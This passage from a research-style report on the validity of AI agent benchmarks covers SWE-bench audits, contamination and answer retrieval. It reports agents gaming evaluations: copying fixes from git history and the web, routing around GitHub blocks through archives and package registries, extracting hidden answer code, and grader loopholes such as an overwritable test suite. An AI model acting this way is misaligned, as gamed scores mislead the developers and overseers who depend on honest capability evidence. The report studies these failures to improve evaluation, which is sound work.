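| Report statistical significance | 9 of 10 | All but MLE-bench |
| Report the score of a trivial agent | 9 of 10 | All but GAIA |
| Plan to update the tasks over time | 9 of 10 | All but MLE-bench |
| Explain how to read scores in light of flaws | 8 of 10 | All but Cybench and MLE-bench |
| Take measures against contamination | 7 of 10 | All but SWE-Lancer, BIRD and MLE-bench |
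| Provide a solver that can complete every task | 4 of 10 | BIRD, WebArena, GAIA, OSWorld |
| Keep the agent away from the reference answers | 2 of 10 | SWE-Lancer, KernelBench |
| State how the test relates to the capability | 0 of 10 | None |

These marks involve some judgement. The paper credits KernelBench with clearing out old data between runs, but elsewhere uses it as an example of a benchmark that failed to do so. The marks also count every item equally, so a benchmark with a fatal flaw can still get a high total. SWE-Lancer meets eight of the ten requirements for task validity, yet an agent could overwrite its tests and score 100% without completing any work.

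Cases like this one explain the paper's claim that flaws can distort performance estimates by up to 100% in relative terms, meaning that an entire score can be false. That figure is a worst case, not the usual error. Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena overstates performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. For KernelBench, they had a language model write extra tests, checked those tests by hand and ran them on code that other researchers had generated. They found that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

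Errors can also make scores too low. The team reports that OSWorld's broken browser tasks understated the score of a leading open-source agent by 28 points. The broken tasks were 13 of 46, which is also 28%, so an error that large would require the agent to have done every one of them correctly.

The main test of the checklist as a repair tool was on CVE-Bench, which measures whether agents can exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications. In one type of attack, the agent tells a database to pause if some condition is true, then uses the length of the delay to infer what the database contains. CVE-Bench's grader looked for the pause command in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even where the database would never run it. This inflated scores by 32.5%. In another attack, the agent has to make the application contact a forbidden server,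 but agents could contact that server themselves. Closing this shortcut reduced success rates by 10%.

Together, the changes cut CVE-Bench's overestimation by 33 percentage points. The original error was on the cautious side because it overstated what models could do, but comparing scores across versions can mislead developers. A new model tested on the corrected benchmark could appear less capable than an older model tested on the original, even if it is better at real attacks.

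Some flaws are too expensive to remove, and Zhu and colleagues want benchmark makers to estimate their effect. In an example based on BIRD, they take the share of wrong reference queries, *e*, to be 11.65% and convert a reported score *s* into an estimate of the true score *p*:

$$p = e + (1-2e)s$$

The top entry's 74.9% becomes 69.1%, and after allowing for sampling error its true rank could be anywhere from 1st to 13th. But the formula assumes that wrong references are equally common among the tasks an agent passed and those it failed. A good agent will probably fail more often where the reference is wrong. If the errors are unrelated to whether the agent's own query is right, then *s* = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*, and solving for *p* gives 82.5%. The same error rate can therefore put the true score below or above the reported one. Determining the direction would require checking which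 of the agent's passes and failures came from wrong references.

### A review of 445 benchmark papers

Ten benchmarks are a small sample. Bean and colleagues looked at many more, starting from 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six major machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini removed papers that were clearly off topic, and 29 experts then selected and reviewed 445. Most of these concern language-model benchmarks in general, so the review's percentages are not estimates for agentic benchmarks.

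The problems often start with the construct, the quality a benchmark is meant to measure. About 78% of the papers defined it, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". In 61% of cases the quality had several parts. One paper described "agentic capabilities" as including recognising what a user wants and producing output in a set structure. A single score cannot show which part a model lacks. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts separately and testing side skills, such as following the answer format, on their own, so that a formatting failure is not mistaken for an inability to reason.

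The choice of tasks was another weakness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their tasks from datasets that were already available, and another 27% took some of them that way. Relying on available datasets can bias a test in ways that are hard to see. For example, students take AIME, a mathematics exam, without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles large numbers.

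Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and 53% offered evidence that their benchmark was valid. The 16% figure is consistent with the checklist's finding that only one agentic benchmark in ten reported statistical significance. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because when two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their chance-adjusted agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The review also omits benchmarks that companies released outside these conferences, some of which matter a great deal in system cards.

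### What the tests leave out

A benchmark can measure its construct well and still not cover the risk a regulator cares about. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names loss of control as one of four systemic risks. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the Code's definition, which concerns people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

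Caban cites an analysis by Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), *Bench-2-CoP*, which found that none of 194,955 benchmark questions tested abilities central to loss of control, such as self-replication and autonomous AI development. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each question with the capabilities and tendencies from the Code that the question tested. On a sample of 597 questions, the model's labels agreed well with those of human experts, with chance-adjusted agreement of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

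The questions come from six benchmarks, none of them agentic. MMLU supplies 59% of the questions and BBQ, a test of social bias, supplies 30%. The rest come from CommonsenseQA, BIG-Bench Hard, TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers listed SWE-bench among the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic report, but excluded it from the analysis. They left out benchmarks of coding accuracy and mathematical precision because they considered these less relevant to safety.

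This makes the finding of zero much less surprising. An exam question can test what a model knows about copying software to another computer, but not whether the model could do it. Tests of AI research ability also existed at the time. Zhu and colleagues' survey includes MLE-bench and RE-Bench, two agentic benchmarks of machine-learning engineering that OpenAI had used in system cards. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also commission specialised evaluations from organisations such as METR and Apollo, but argue that these are not part of the standard public evidence. The count supports that limited claim, since a developer could not use these six question sets to show that it had assessed loss of control.

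Even where the study found coverage, the questions may measure something else. It counts 88,648 MMLU questions as tests of hallucination because a wrong answer to a factual question is a false statement, although the model may simply not know the answer. Most of the questions labelled as misalignment tests are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories. A model could answer all of them correctly and still act against its users' wishes.

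There is evidence from outside question sets, but it is hard to combine. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes the evidence on the relevant capabilities and tendencies as "scattered and unevenly evaluated". It lists the properties that could contribute to loss of control and rates how plausible the evidence makes each one, from highly implausible to highly plausible. A regulator can use such ratings to see which properties have experimental support and which remain speculative, though each rating depends on the validity of the tests it is based on.

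## Faulty tasks and faulty tests: the audits of SWE-bench

Several teams have looked for false fails (correct solutions marked wrong) and false passes (incorrect solutions marked right) in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Their estimates of the share of faulty tasks range from about 5% to 66%, partly because they examined different tasks and counted different things.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

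By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any problem they reported.

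OpenAI concluded that 82 of these tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests were too narrow, enforcing details of the original fix that a correct solution could do without. In 26 tasks (18.8%), the tests were too wide, checking for features not requested in the issue. The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

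The task pylint-4551 has narrow tests. A user reports that pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, ignores type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who fixed this wrote a new function, `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by name, but the issue doesn't mention that name. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function therefore fails with an import error before the tests run.

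The task sympy-18199 has wide tests. The issue reports that the function `nthroot_mod`, which solves equations of the form *x<sup>n</sup>* = *a* mod *p*, misses the solution *x* = 0 when *a* is divisible by *p*. The developer's original change fixed this and two other issues, and also made the function work when *p* is not prime. The tests cover all three issues, but the agent sees only the first. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the bug they had read about but failed the tests for the other two issues.

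The 59.4% rate applies only to the 138 tasks in the audit, which OpenAI chose because o3 often failed them. Tests that reject correct solutions are one cause of failure, so faulty tasks were probably much more common in this sample than in the rest of the benchmark. OpenAI found faults in 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, but the total could be higher because it did not review the other 362 in this audit.

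If nobody could pass the 82 tasks fairly, the highest meaningful score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which the company took as a sign that the model had seen the answers in training. A higher score near the top of the scale may therefore reflect more memorized answers.

Estimating the rate for the whole benchmark also requires checking the tasks that models pass. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, gave two language models the issue and tests for each of the 500 tasks and asked whether every reasonable, correct fix would pass. Both models answered no for 117 tasks (23%). On tasks classified as sound or faulty from earlier evidence, the pair caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

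Aggarwal and Hu then checked these verdicts by running code. They collected 2,186 patches from leading agents that had failed the fail-to-pass tests on the flagged tasks but had passed the regression tests. A language model loosened the tests' requirements where the issues left them open, and 61% of the patches then passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so they also had the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches for those tasks passed. The difference is good evidence that many of the flagged tests were too strict, although the model that loosened them was also one of the two judges, and a patch that passes a looser test may still be wrong.

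### Tests that let wrong solutions through

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified was poorly suited to finding false passes because it examined tasks that o3 tended to fail. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead examined 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard, and used a language model to write stronger tests. The model first wrote tests for relevant code that the existing tests never ran. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch any that still passed.

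The new tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. The team examined 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) also found incorrect patches that passed every test the projects' developers had written. A faulty extra change to the program's behaviour was the cause in 36.4% of the patches that were certainly wrong.

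However, deciding what counts as a false pass can be difficult. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, Django has to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original tests use a text password. The new tests also try other types, such as whole numbers, and reject 25 patches that don't convert them to text. But the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, is about how Django passes the password and doesn't mention other types. Reviewers could therefore disagree about whether the original tests were too weak or the new ones are too broad.

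Yu and colleagues inspected the 500 new sets of tests and found that 53 depended on details of the original fix. They corrected these before reporting their main results. Excluding the 53 tasks still leaves 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%.

Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests, and counting every patch that then passed would raise the top 30 agents' scores by 6.6 to 12 percentage points. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests, which lowered the scores of an earlier group of 30 top agents by an average of 14.6 points. False fails and false passes may partly cancel out in an average score, but they affect agents unequally. The looser tests changed the rank of 28 of the 30 agents, and the stronger tests changed the rank of all 30 in the earlier group.

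### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

On the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and published the results in July 2026. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two groups of reviewers then studied those 286 tasks in more depth:

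- **Investigator agents** built on OpenAI's coding tool Codex worked inside each project's code. They could run the tests and check whether the project's conventions settled a point that the instructions left open. After several independent investigations of each task, a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- **Experienced engineers** reviewed each task in groups of five. They formed a view from the instructions, tests and reference solution before they read the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

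OpenAI sorted the faults into four main kinds. The first two, "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts", were new names for the narrow tests and wide tests it had found in SWE-bench Verified. The third was low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. The fourth was misleading prompts, which point the model towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, where the instructions specify a single space but the hidden test requires two.

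The reviewers disagreed most about low-coverage tests. The engineers chose these as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so both totals could be missing faults in those tasks. OpenAI called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers when it withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

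### How a model can pass broken tasks

A score of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro means that the model passed 587 of the 731 tasks. If the engineers were right about the 249 broken ones, only 482 tasks were sound. Even if the model passed every sound task, the number of passes on broken tasks was at least

$$587 - 482 = 105$$

Weak tests could explain some of these passes, but they were the main fault in only about 69 tasks. At least 36 passes were therefore on tasks with other main faults, most of which should make a correct solution more likely to fail. The agents' smaller count of broken tasks leads to a similar result:

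| | Engineers' count | Agents' count |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 249 | 200 |
| Sound tasks | 482 | 531 |
| Fewest possible passes on broken tasks | 105 | 56 |
| Tasks with weak tests as the main fault | 69 | 30 |
| Passes that weak tests cannot explain | 36 | 26 |

By either count, a model that passed every sound task and every task with weak tests would score only 75% to 77%. A model could have scored higher in several ways.

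One explanation for the 36 passes is that a strict test rejects only some correct solutions. The agent may make the same choice as the original developer, especially if it follows the style of the surrounding code. On SWE-bench Verified, the top 30 agents solved an average of 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged, compared with 88% of the others. If the best model also solved 31% of the 180 Pro tasks that the engineers considered broken for reasons other than weak tests, it would pass about 56 of them. This is more than enough to explain the 36 passes, although it compares two different benchmarks.

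The reviewers may also have judged some tasks too harshly, or weak tests may have been a secondary fault in others. The engineers often gave a task more than one label.

The model might also have remembered the original fix or found it online. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model copied fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to the site, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The loss of 114 is also more than enough to explain the gap. The score alone cannot show how much each explanation contributed.

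### Why the estimates differ

Brand and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI in June 2025, estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were faulty. They inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved, and found that 14 had an unclear issue or overly strict tests. Applying that rate to all 85 gave an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark, and including tasks that only one or two agents had solved raised it to 10%.

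OpenAI's review process is a more likely reason than the choice of tasks for why it found faults in 59.4% of its sample, while Brand and Denain found them in 35% of theirs. At least six engineers looked at each of OpenAI's tasks, and a report from any one of them was enough to prompt a further check. Brand and Denain chose tasks that all five agents had failed, while o3 sometimes solved some of OpenAI's, so faults should have been more common in Brand and Denain's sample. They also say that they judged strictly, to estimate an upper limit.

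METR found even fewer false fails. As part of a larger study, it asked people who maintain three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 31 patches that the grader had rejected. The patches covered 27 issues, and the grader had rejected a valid patch on only one of them (3.7%). The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1% to 18%. None of the three projects was Django, which supplies nearly half the benchmark. The maintainers also judged whether they would accept a patch into the project, so they could reject one that worked but was badly written.

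METR and OpenAI also measured different things. METR looked for valid patches among agents' failures, and a patch can be wrong even when the task's tests are faulty. The share of failures that are false also depends on how good the agent is. Suppose that 10% of a benchmark's tasks have tests that reject every correct solution, and the rest are sound. An agent that can do 40% of the tasks will fail 64% of them, and about one failure in 16 will be false. An agent that can do 95% will fail 14.5%, and about two-thirds of its failures will be false. METR's sample came from a study that included models from as early as mid-2024, while OpenAI sought out the tasks that a stronger model still failed, so both could be right about what they measured.

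Much of the disagreement between audits of SWE-bench Pro comes from how they define a broken task. A developer who independently audited the whole public set reported that 15% to 24% of its tasks were unsolvable. That range includes tasks with ambiguous issues or overly narrow tests, but not those with weak tests, which make a task easier. If OpenAI's audit had also excluded tasks whose main fault was weak tests, its engineers would have counted about 25% of the benchmark as broken and its agents about 23%, both near the top of the developer's range.

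The largest figure comes from Scale AI, which created SWE-bench Pro. For version 2, Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks (66%). In 247 of these, the main change was to the grading setup or the container. Many of those changes only stopped the grader from running a project's whole test suite when it needed just part of it, and the old grader may often have graded correctly. In 156 tasks (21% of the 731), the main problem was a test that contradicted the instructions or checked something they didn't state.

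| Source | What they examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | 40 Verified tasks that five agents all failed | Unclear issues or overly strict tests | 14 of 40, or 5–10% of the benchmark by extrapolation |
| OpenAI | 138 Verified tasks that o3 often failed | Serious faults in the tests or the issue | 82 of 138, or at least 16% of the benchmark |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 500 Verified tasks | Tests that reject at least one reasonable fix | 23% |
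| METR | Rejected patches on 27 Verified tasks | Valid patches that the grader rejected | 1 of 27 |
| OpenAI | 286 suspicious tasks out of 731 in Pro | Faults in either direction | 27–34% of the benchmark |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 731 public Pro tasks | Tests that reject at least one reasonable fix | 35% |
| Dan and colleagues | All 731 public Pro tasks | Tasks they repaired or removed | 66% |

The evidence for SWE-bench Pro is therefore more consistent than it appears from the headline figures. In roughly a fifth to a quarter of the public tasks, a correct solution could fail because the instructions and tests did not match. Aggarwal and Hu's 35% is higher partly because they count a task as faulty if its tests would reject at least one reasonable fix, even if most developers would write one that passes. They also had no set of Pro tasks known to be sound, so they could not measure how often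 their judges wrongly flagged Pro tasks.

### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest fix is to remove faulty tasks. OpenAI's 93 reviewers did this for SWE-bench Verified, but many faulty tasks remained. Epoch AI says in *SWE-bench Verified* that it runs only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own infrastructure. Faulty tasks are easy to remove once found, but scores on different subsets are not directly comparable.

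Dan and colleagues tried to keep more of the tasks by correcting the instructions. In one task, an agent has to list the applications on a Mac. The test checks for the name "Sample", but the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app", so the team added an instruction to remove the ending. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or its solution, then had to complete the corrected version from the instructions alone. The team generally discarded tasks with faulty tests, because changing a test to fit the instructions would change what the benchmark measured.

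This work took 23 engineers 404 hours, about two hours for each of the 200 tasks that the final round of automated audits had flagged. The new version has 642 tasks, and Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of them. Better instructions account for part of the improvement. Of 18 corrected tasks that every agent configuration had previously failed, all the leading systems now solve 15. However, the repaired benchmark leaves almost no room to distinguish the best models. The team offers a harder set of 51 tasks, but it does not separate the top four systems either.

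Yu and colleagues used language models to strengthen tests for $4.98 per task, compared with $80 for an earlier method. But the new tests can be too strict. The team inspected all 500 sets of tests by hand and found that 53 were too strict, so the cost of a reliable repair includes human checking as well as the model's fees.

Another option is to build a new benchmark, as the company Datacurve did with DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks from 91 projects. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve found that SWE-bench Pro's graders gave the wrong verdict in about a third of the trials it reviewed. Datacurve has an interest in showing that the older benchmark is worse. However, The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from the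 projects' histories.

DeepSWE's hand-written checks have faults too. *Veritas* (2026) describes a test on 106 DeepSWE tasks that removed one block of changes from each reference fix. On 36 of the tasks, the shortened fix still received full marks. Some of the removed blocks may not have mattered, but the result suggests that many of the checks would accept an incomplete fix.

After auditing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended investing in privately written tasks and cited GDPval, which uses expert authors and human graders, as a model. An expert can write instructions and grading criteria that match, but OpenAI calls this approach "resource-intensive". Private tasks are also harder for outsiders to check, and much of the evidence about SWE-bench's faults exists because its tasks and many agents' patches are public. Human graders are also inconsistent. When METR gave maintainers the original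 human fixes, which the projects had already accepted, the maintainers approved only 68%.

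## Answers the model has seen or can look up

Even when a task is clear and its tests are fair, a pass can mislead if the agent did not work out the answer itself. This can happen through contamination, where the model saw the problem or its solution during training, or through answer retrieval, where the agent finds an existing solution while working on the task. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that retrieval can affect even a benchmark that is newer than the model. Cutting off internet access prevents most retrieval but does not change what the model remembers from training.

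When a benchmark is built from public bugs that have already been fixed, a model may have seen the fixes in training or may be able to look them up. The fix for a SWE-bench task is on GitHub, and the project's release notes may describe it. AI companies train their models on this kind of material. An agent given the old code can also look for the new code online or in the project's git history, the record of every saved version. Some benchmark containers included that history with the later versions still in it.

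### What models remember

GPT-5.2 solved 31 near-impossible tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which was one of OpenAI's first signs of contamination. In one of these tasks, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had "maybe added" this parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django did add it in 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about every task in the benchmark. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's ID, description, tests and original fix, and 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details. GPT-5 could change the instructions, write the opening words of the model's reply and adapt its approach. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained, and graded the contamination from "none"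 to "strong". Because GPT-5 could accidentally give the answer away, another judge checked the strong cases for leaks. Staff then reviewed the strong cases that OpenAI published as examples.

All three models recalled details of some tasks, but the published examples are not equally convincing:

- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only a task's ID. It returned details from the bug report and the complete fix, with the right file, line numbers and new pattern for checking usernames. This is hard to explain unless the model had seen the fix.
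- **GPT-5.2** received a hint that a login function "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". It wrote the same two lines that Django's developer had added, including a check on the password that the hint didn't mention. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but GPT-5.2 put the lines earlier in the function, where they would block some valid logins.
- **Claude Opus 4.5** quoted a comment and several lines of code from astropy, an astronomy library. However, the fix consisted of deleting those lines, so Claude could have learned them from an older copy of astropy without ever seeing the fix.

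Together, the results are good evidence that the models had seen some of the benchmark's material, but they do not show how many points the models gained from it. A model may remember the fix for a bug it could have solved anyway, or fail to recall a fix during a normal run, when nobody prompts it to. OpenAI did not report how many tasks produced strong cases. The 31 near-impossible tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, but the gain could be smaller or larger than that. GPT-5.2 may have passed some of them by guessing the developer's choices, and its memory may also have helped on ordinary tasks.

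One defence is to change the parts of a test that a model could have memorised. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses altered versions of some public tests. For example, it changes the account balances in tests for the Ethereum blockchain, so an agent that hard-codes the published outputs will fail.

OpenAI's probe found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. Deng and colleagues had called the benchmark "contamination-resistant", partly because its code is under copyleft licences. These licences discourage companies from training on the code but don't stop an agent from reading it online.

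### What agents look up

In June 2026, Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, published a study of retrieval on SWE-bench Pro. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain explains that an auditing model read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 at its "Max" effort setting. The auditor saw the task and the transcript but not whether the attempt had passed. It concluded that the agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts. Across all attempts, the agent found the fix on the web in 57% and in the git history in 9%.

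Cursor then reran the benchmark with both routes restricted. It removed the project's history before the agent started, restored it for grading, and blocked all internet access except to package registries, the sites where programmers download libraries. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

The drop is much smaller than the 63% figure might suggest. Successes that used retrieval accounted for about 55 of the original 87.1 points (63%), yet the model lost only 14.1. If nothing else changed, it could solve about three-quarters of those tasks without the published fix. Similarly, when Dan and colleagues blocked GitHub, about two-thirds of the tasks previously solved by copying were still solved. They also cite a separate repair of the benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes. Chance variation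 between runs would have produced more equal numbers.

Cursor's 14.1 points is only an approximate measure of retrieval. The restrictions may have blocked some legitimate uses of the web, which would make the estimate too high. They also left a gap, because a package registry may hold a later version of the library the agent is repairing. CAISI found OpenAI's o3 downloading newer versions of libraries to read the corrected code. The wording of the prompt also matters, as Jain reports that attempts to cheat increased when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping.

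Cursor has an interest in these results because its product competes with Anthropic's and it promotes its own benchmark, CursorBench, which uses private code. But it reported that its own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro in the study. That makes it less likely that Cursor designed the study to favor itself.

More capable models do not always retrieve answers more often. Opus 4.6 lost less than one point in Cursor's study, and the GPT models generally lost less than the newer Claude models. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined transcripts of passing attempts on SWE-bench Pro for Scale AI, which created the benchmark. They counted a task if any passing attempt contained confirmed cheating. Getting reference solutions from git history was an especially common form. The share of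 tasks counted was 24% for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for Fable 5 and 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 11% for the later Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra. Access to the web and git history varied between runs, so some of these differences may come from the set-up.

The best scores on SWE-bench Pro no longer depend on looking up answers. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the repaired version while working in a container that could connect only to the model itself. Remembering answers from training could still have helped, because the tasks come from public code and the original benchmark appeared in 2025.

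### The same problem elsewhere

Leaked history also affected a score on SWE-bench Verified. IQuestLab's *IQuest-Coder-V1 Model Family* reports a score of 76.2% for the lab's coding model. According to a technical review titled *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the lab had first claimed 81.4%, slightly above the 80.9% that OpenAI gave as the best score that February. The lab had used outdated containers in which the model could see future changes to the code, and corrected the figure after running the official version.

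During a weekend of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, the AI company Poolside's Laguna M.1 model improved by 20% on SWE-bench Pro, to about 64%. That score would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) reports that the team became suspicious of the sudden jump because the model had not improved in the same way on other benchmarks. They found that it was taking fixes from the git history.

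Even with that route closed, agents tried to copy the projects from GitHub. When the team blocked GitHub, the agents searched web archives, package registries and another code-hosting site. Some of these attempts failed. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) states that the official versions of all four agentic benchmarks it used were open to cheating through git history or web search. For its published scores, the company removed the leaked history, then checked the transcripts with a judge model and by hand, and found no significant cheating.

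OpenAI built EVMbench with the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec to test whether agents can find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. Its 120 flaws come from 40 security audits. The agents have no web access, so they cannot look up the audit reports, but most of those reports were public in 2024 and 2025. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that carries out such audits, noted that the training data of the best-performing models extended to between May and August 2025, and concluded that the models had probably seen many of the reports. It inferred this from the dates and did not test what the models remembered.

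OpenZeppelin also looked at the newest audits, which the models were least likely to have memorised, and judged that at least four of the flaws classed as serious could not be exploited. Using recent tasks reduces the risk of contamination, but the tasks still need to be checked for errors.

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, tested agents on 22 real attacks that happened after all the models they tested were released. The best agent found 65% of the new flaws, compared with 47.5% of those in EVMbench, which suggests that memory was not the main reason for the models' success at finding flaws. But five agents failed in all 110 attempts to exploit the new flaws, while the best agent scored 61.1% on EVMbench's exploit tasks.

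Neither comparison isolates contamination. Each new case had a single flaw that a real attacker had already used, which may have made the flaw easier to find. An exploit counted as successful only if the agent made a profit on a copy of the live blockchain without hints, which is a stricter test than EVMbench's.

### The case for letting agents look things up

Programmers routinely search the web, and few employers would want an agent that refused to. Adams and colleagues describe an agent working on a graphics task in Terminal-Bench that found a small program on its author's website that solved a similar problem. The agent used the program as inspiration without copying it directly. They argue that relating a problem to one already solved is an important engineering skill, and that a test without web access would be less like the work they want to measure.

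CAISI suggests distinguishing legitimate research from cheating by asking whether the information would be available in the situation the test imitates. An engineer fixing a new bug can read documentation and study similar code, but nobody has published the fix yet. An agent that copies the developer's later fix is therefore using information it would not have in real work.

Sometimes a fix really does exist, for instance in a newer version of a library that a company uses. Looking it up is then the right thing to do. How much credit retrieval deserves depends on how often this happens. Suppose a company's bugs are as hard as those in SWE-bench Pro, and a share *f* of them have a published fix that is as easy to find. Cursor's two scores for Opus 4.8 Max then imply a success rate of

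$$73.0 + 14.1f$$

If one bug in ten has such a fix, the model would solve about 74.4%, much closer to the restricted score than to the original 87.1%. For bugs in a company's private code, *f* is close to zero.

### Which arguments it affects

Retrieval and contamination, like other errors that inflate a score, do little to weaken an argument that a model lacks dangerous skills. Failing a test of those skills is stronger evidence of inability when the answers are online than when they aren't. Blocking web access can weaken the argument, because a real attacker would have that access.

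When a developer uses a benchmark to judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, answers the model has seen or can look up can lead the developer to add safeguards too early. Cybench, for example, uses hacking challenges in which the agent must obtain a secret string. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge by finding the string or a walkthrough online, so those passes are poor evidence that it can break into a computer.

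Retrieving answers is also relevant to a safe-conduct argument, especially if the agent has been told not to. Poolside added an instruction not to use online solutions or copy from the project's history. In early tests on a version of its model that was particularly prone to cheating, the instruction reduced this behaviour but did not stop it. Copying without such an instruction is weaker evidence of misconduct, because the agent may have had no reason to think it was forbidden.

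Model choice suffers most, because models differ in how much they gain from retrieval. Cursor also tested models on SWE-bench Multilingual, which uses bugs from projects in several programming languages. Five of its results show how the ranking can change:

| Model and effort setting | Standard access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
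| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

When access is restricted, Composer 2.5 drops from second place to last among these five, and Opus 4.6 rises from last to second. Some of the gaps are small enough that another run might change the order. Still, a buyer who relied on the standard scores to pick an agent for private code could easily have chosen the wrong one.

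## Exploiting the scoring system

An agent that copies a published fix usually submits working code. An agent can also pass by interfering with the test itself, and then it may not have done the task. Evaluators call this cheating or reward hacking, but they disagree on what counts.

### What counts as cheating

METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer to one of METR's tasks. Three other kinds of pass fall outside the definition:

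- **Contamination** breaks no rule of the test, because the model is only writing down what it remembers.
- **An honest false pass** occurs when an agent tries to solve the task and gets it wrong, but the tests miss the mistake.
- **A permitted shortcut** is a quick route that the task allows. Claude Opus 4.5's loophole in the airline policy is an example, because the agent stayed within the written rules.

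Looking up an answer during the test is cheating if the task forbids it or if the agent exploits a leak in the environment to find it.

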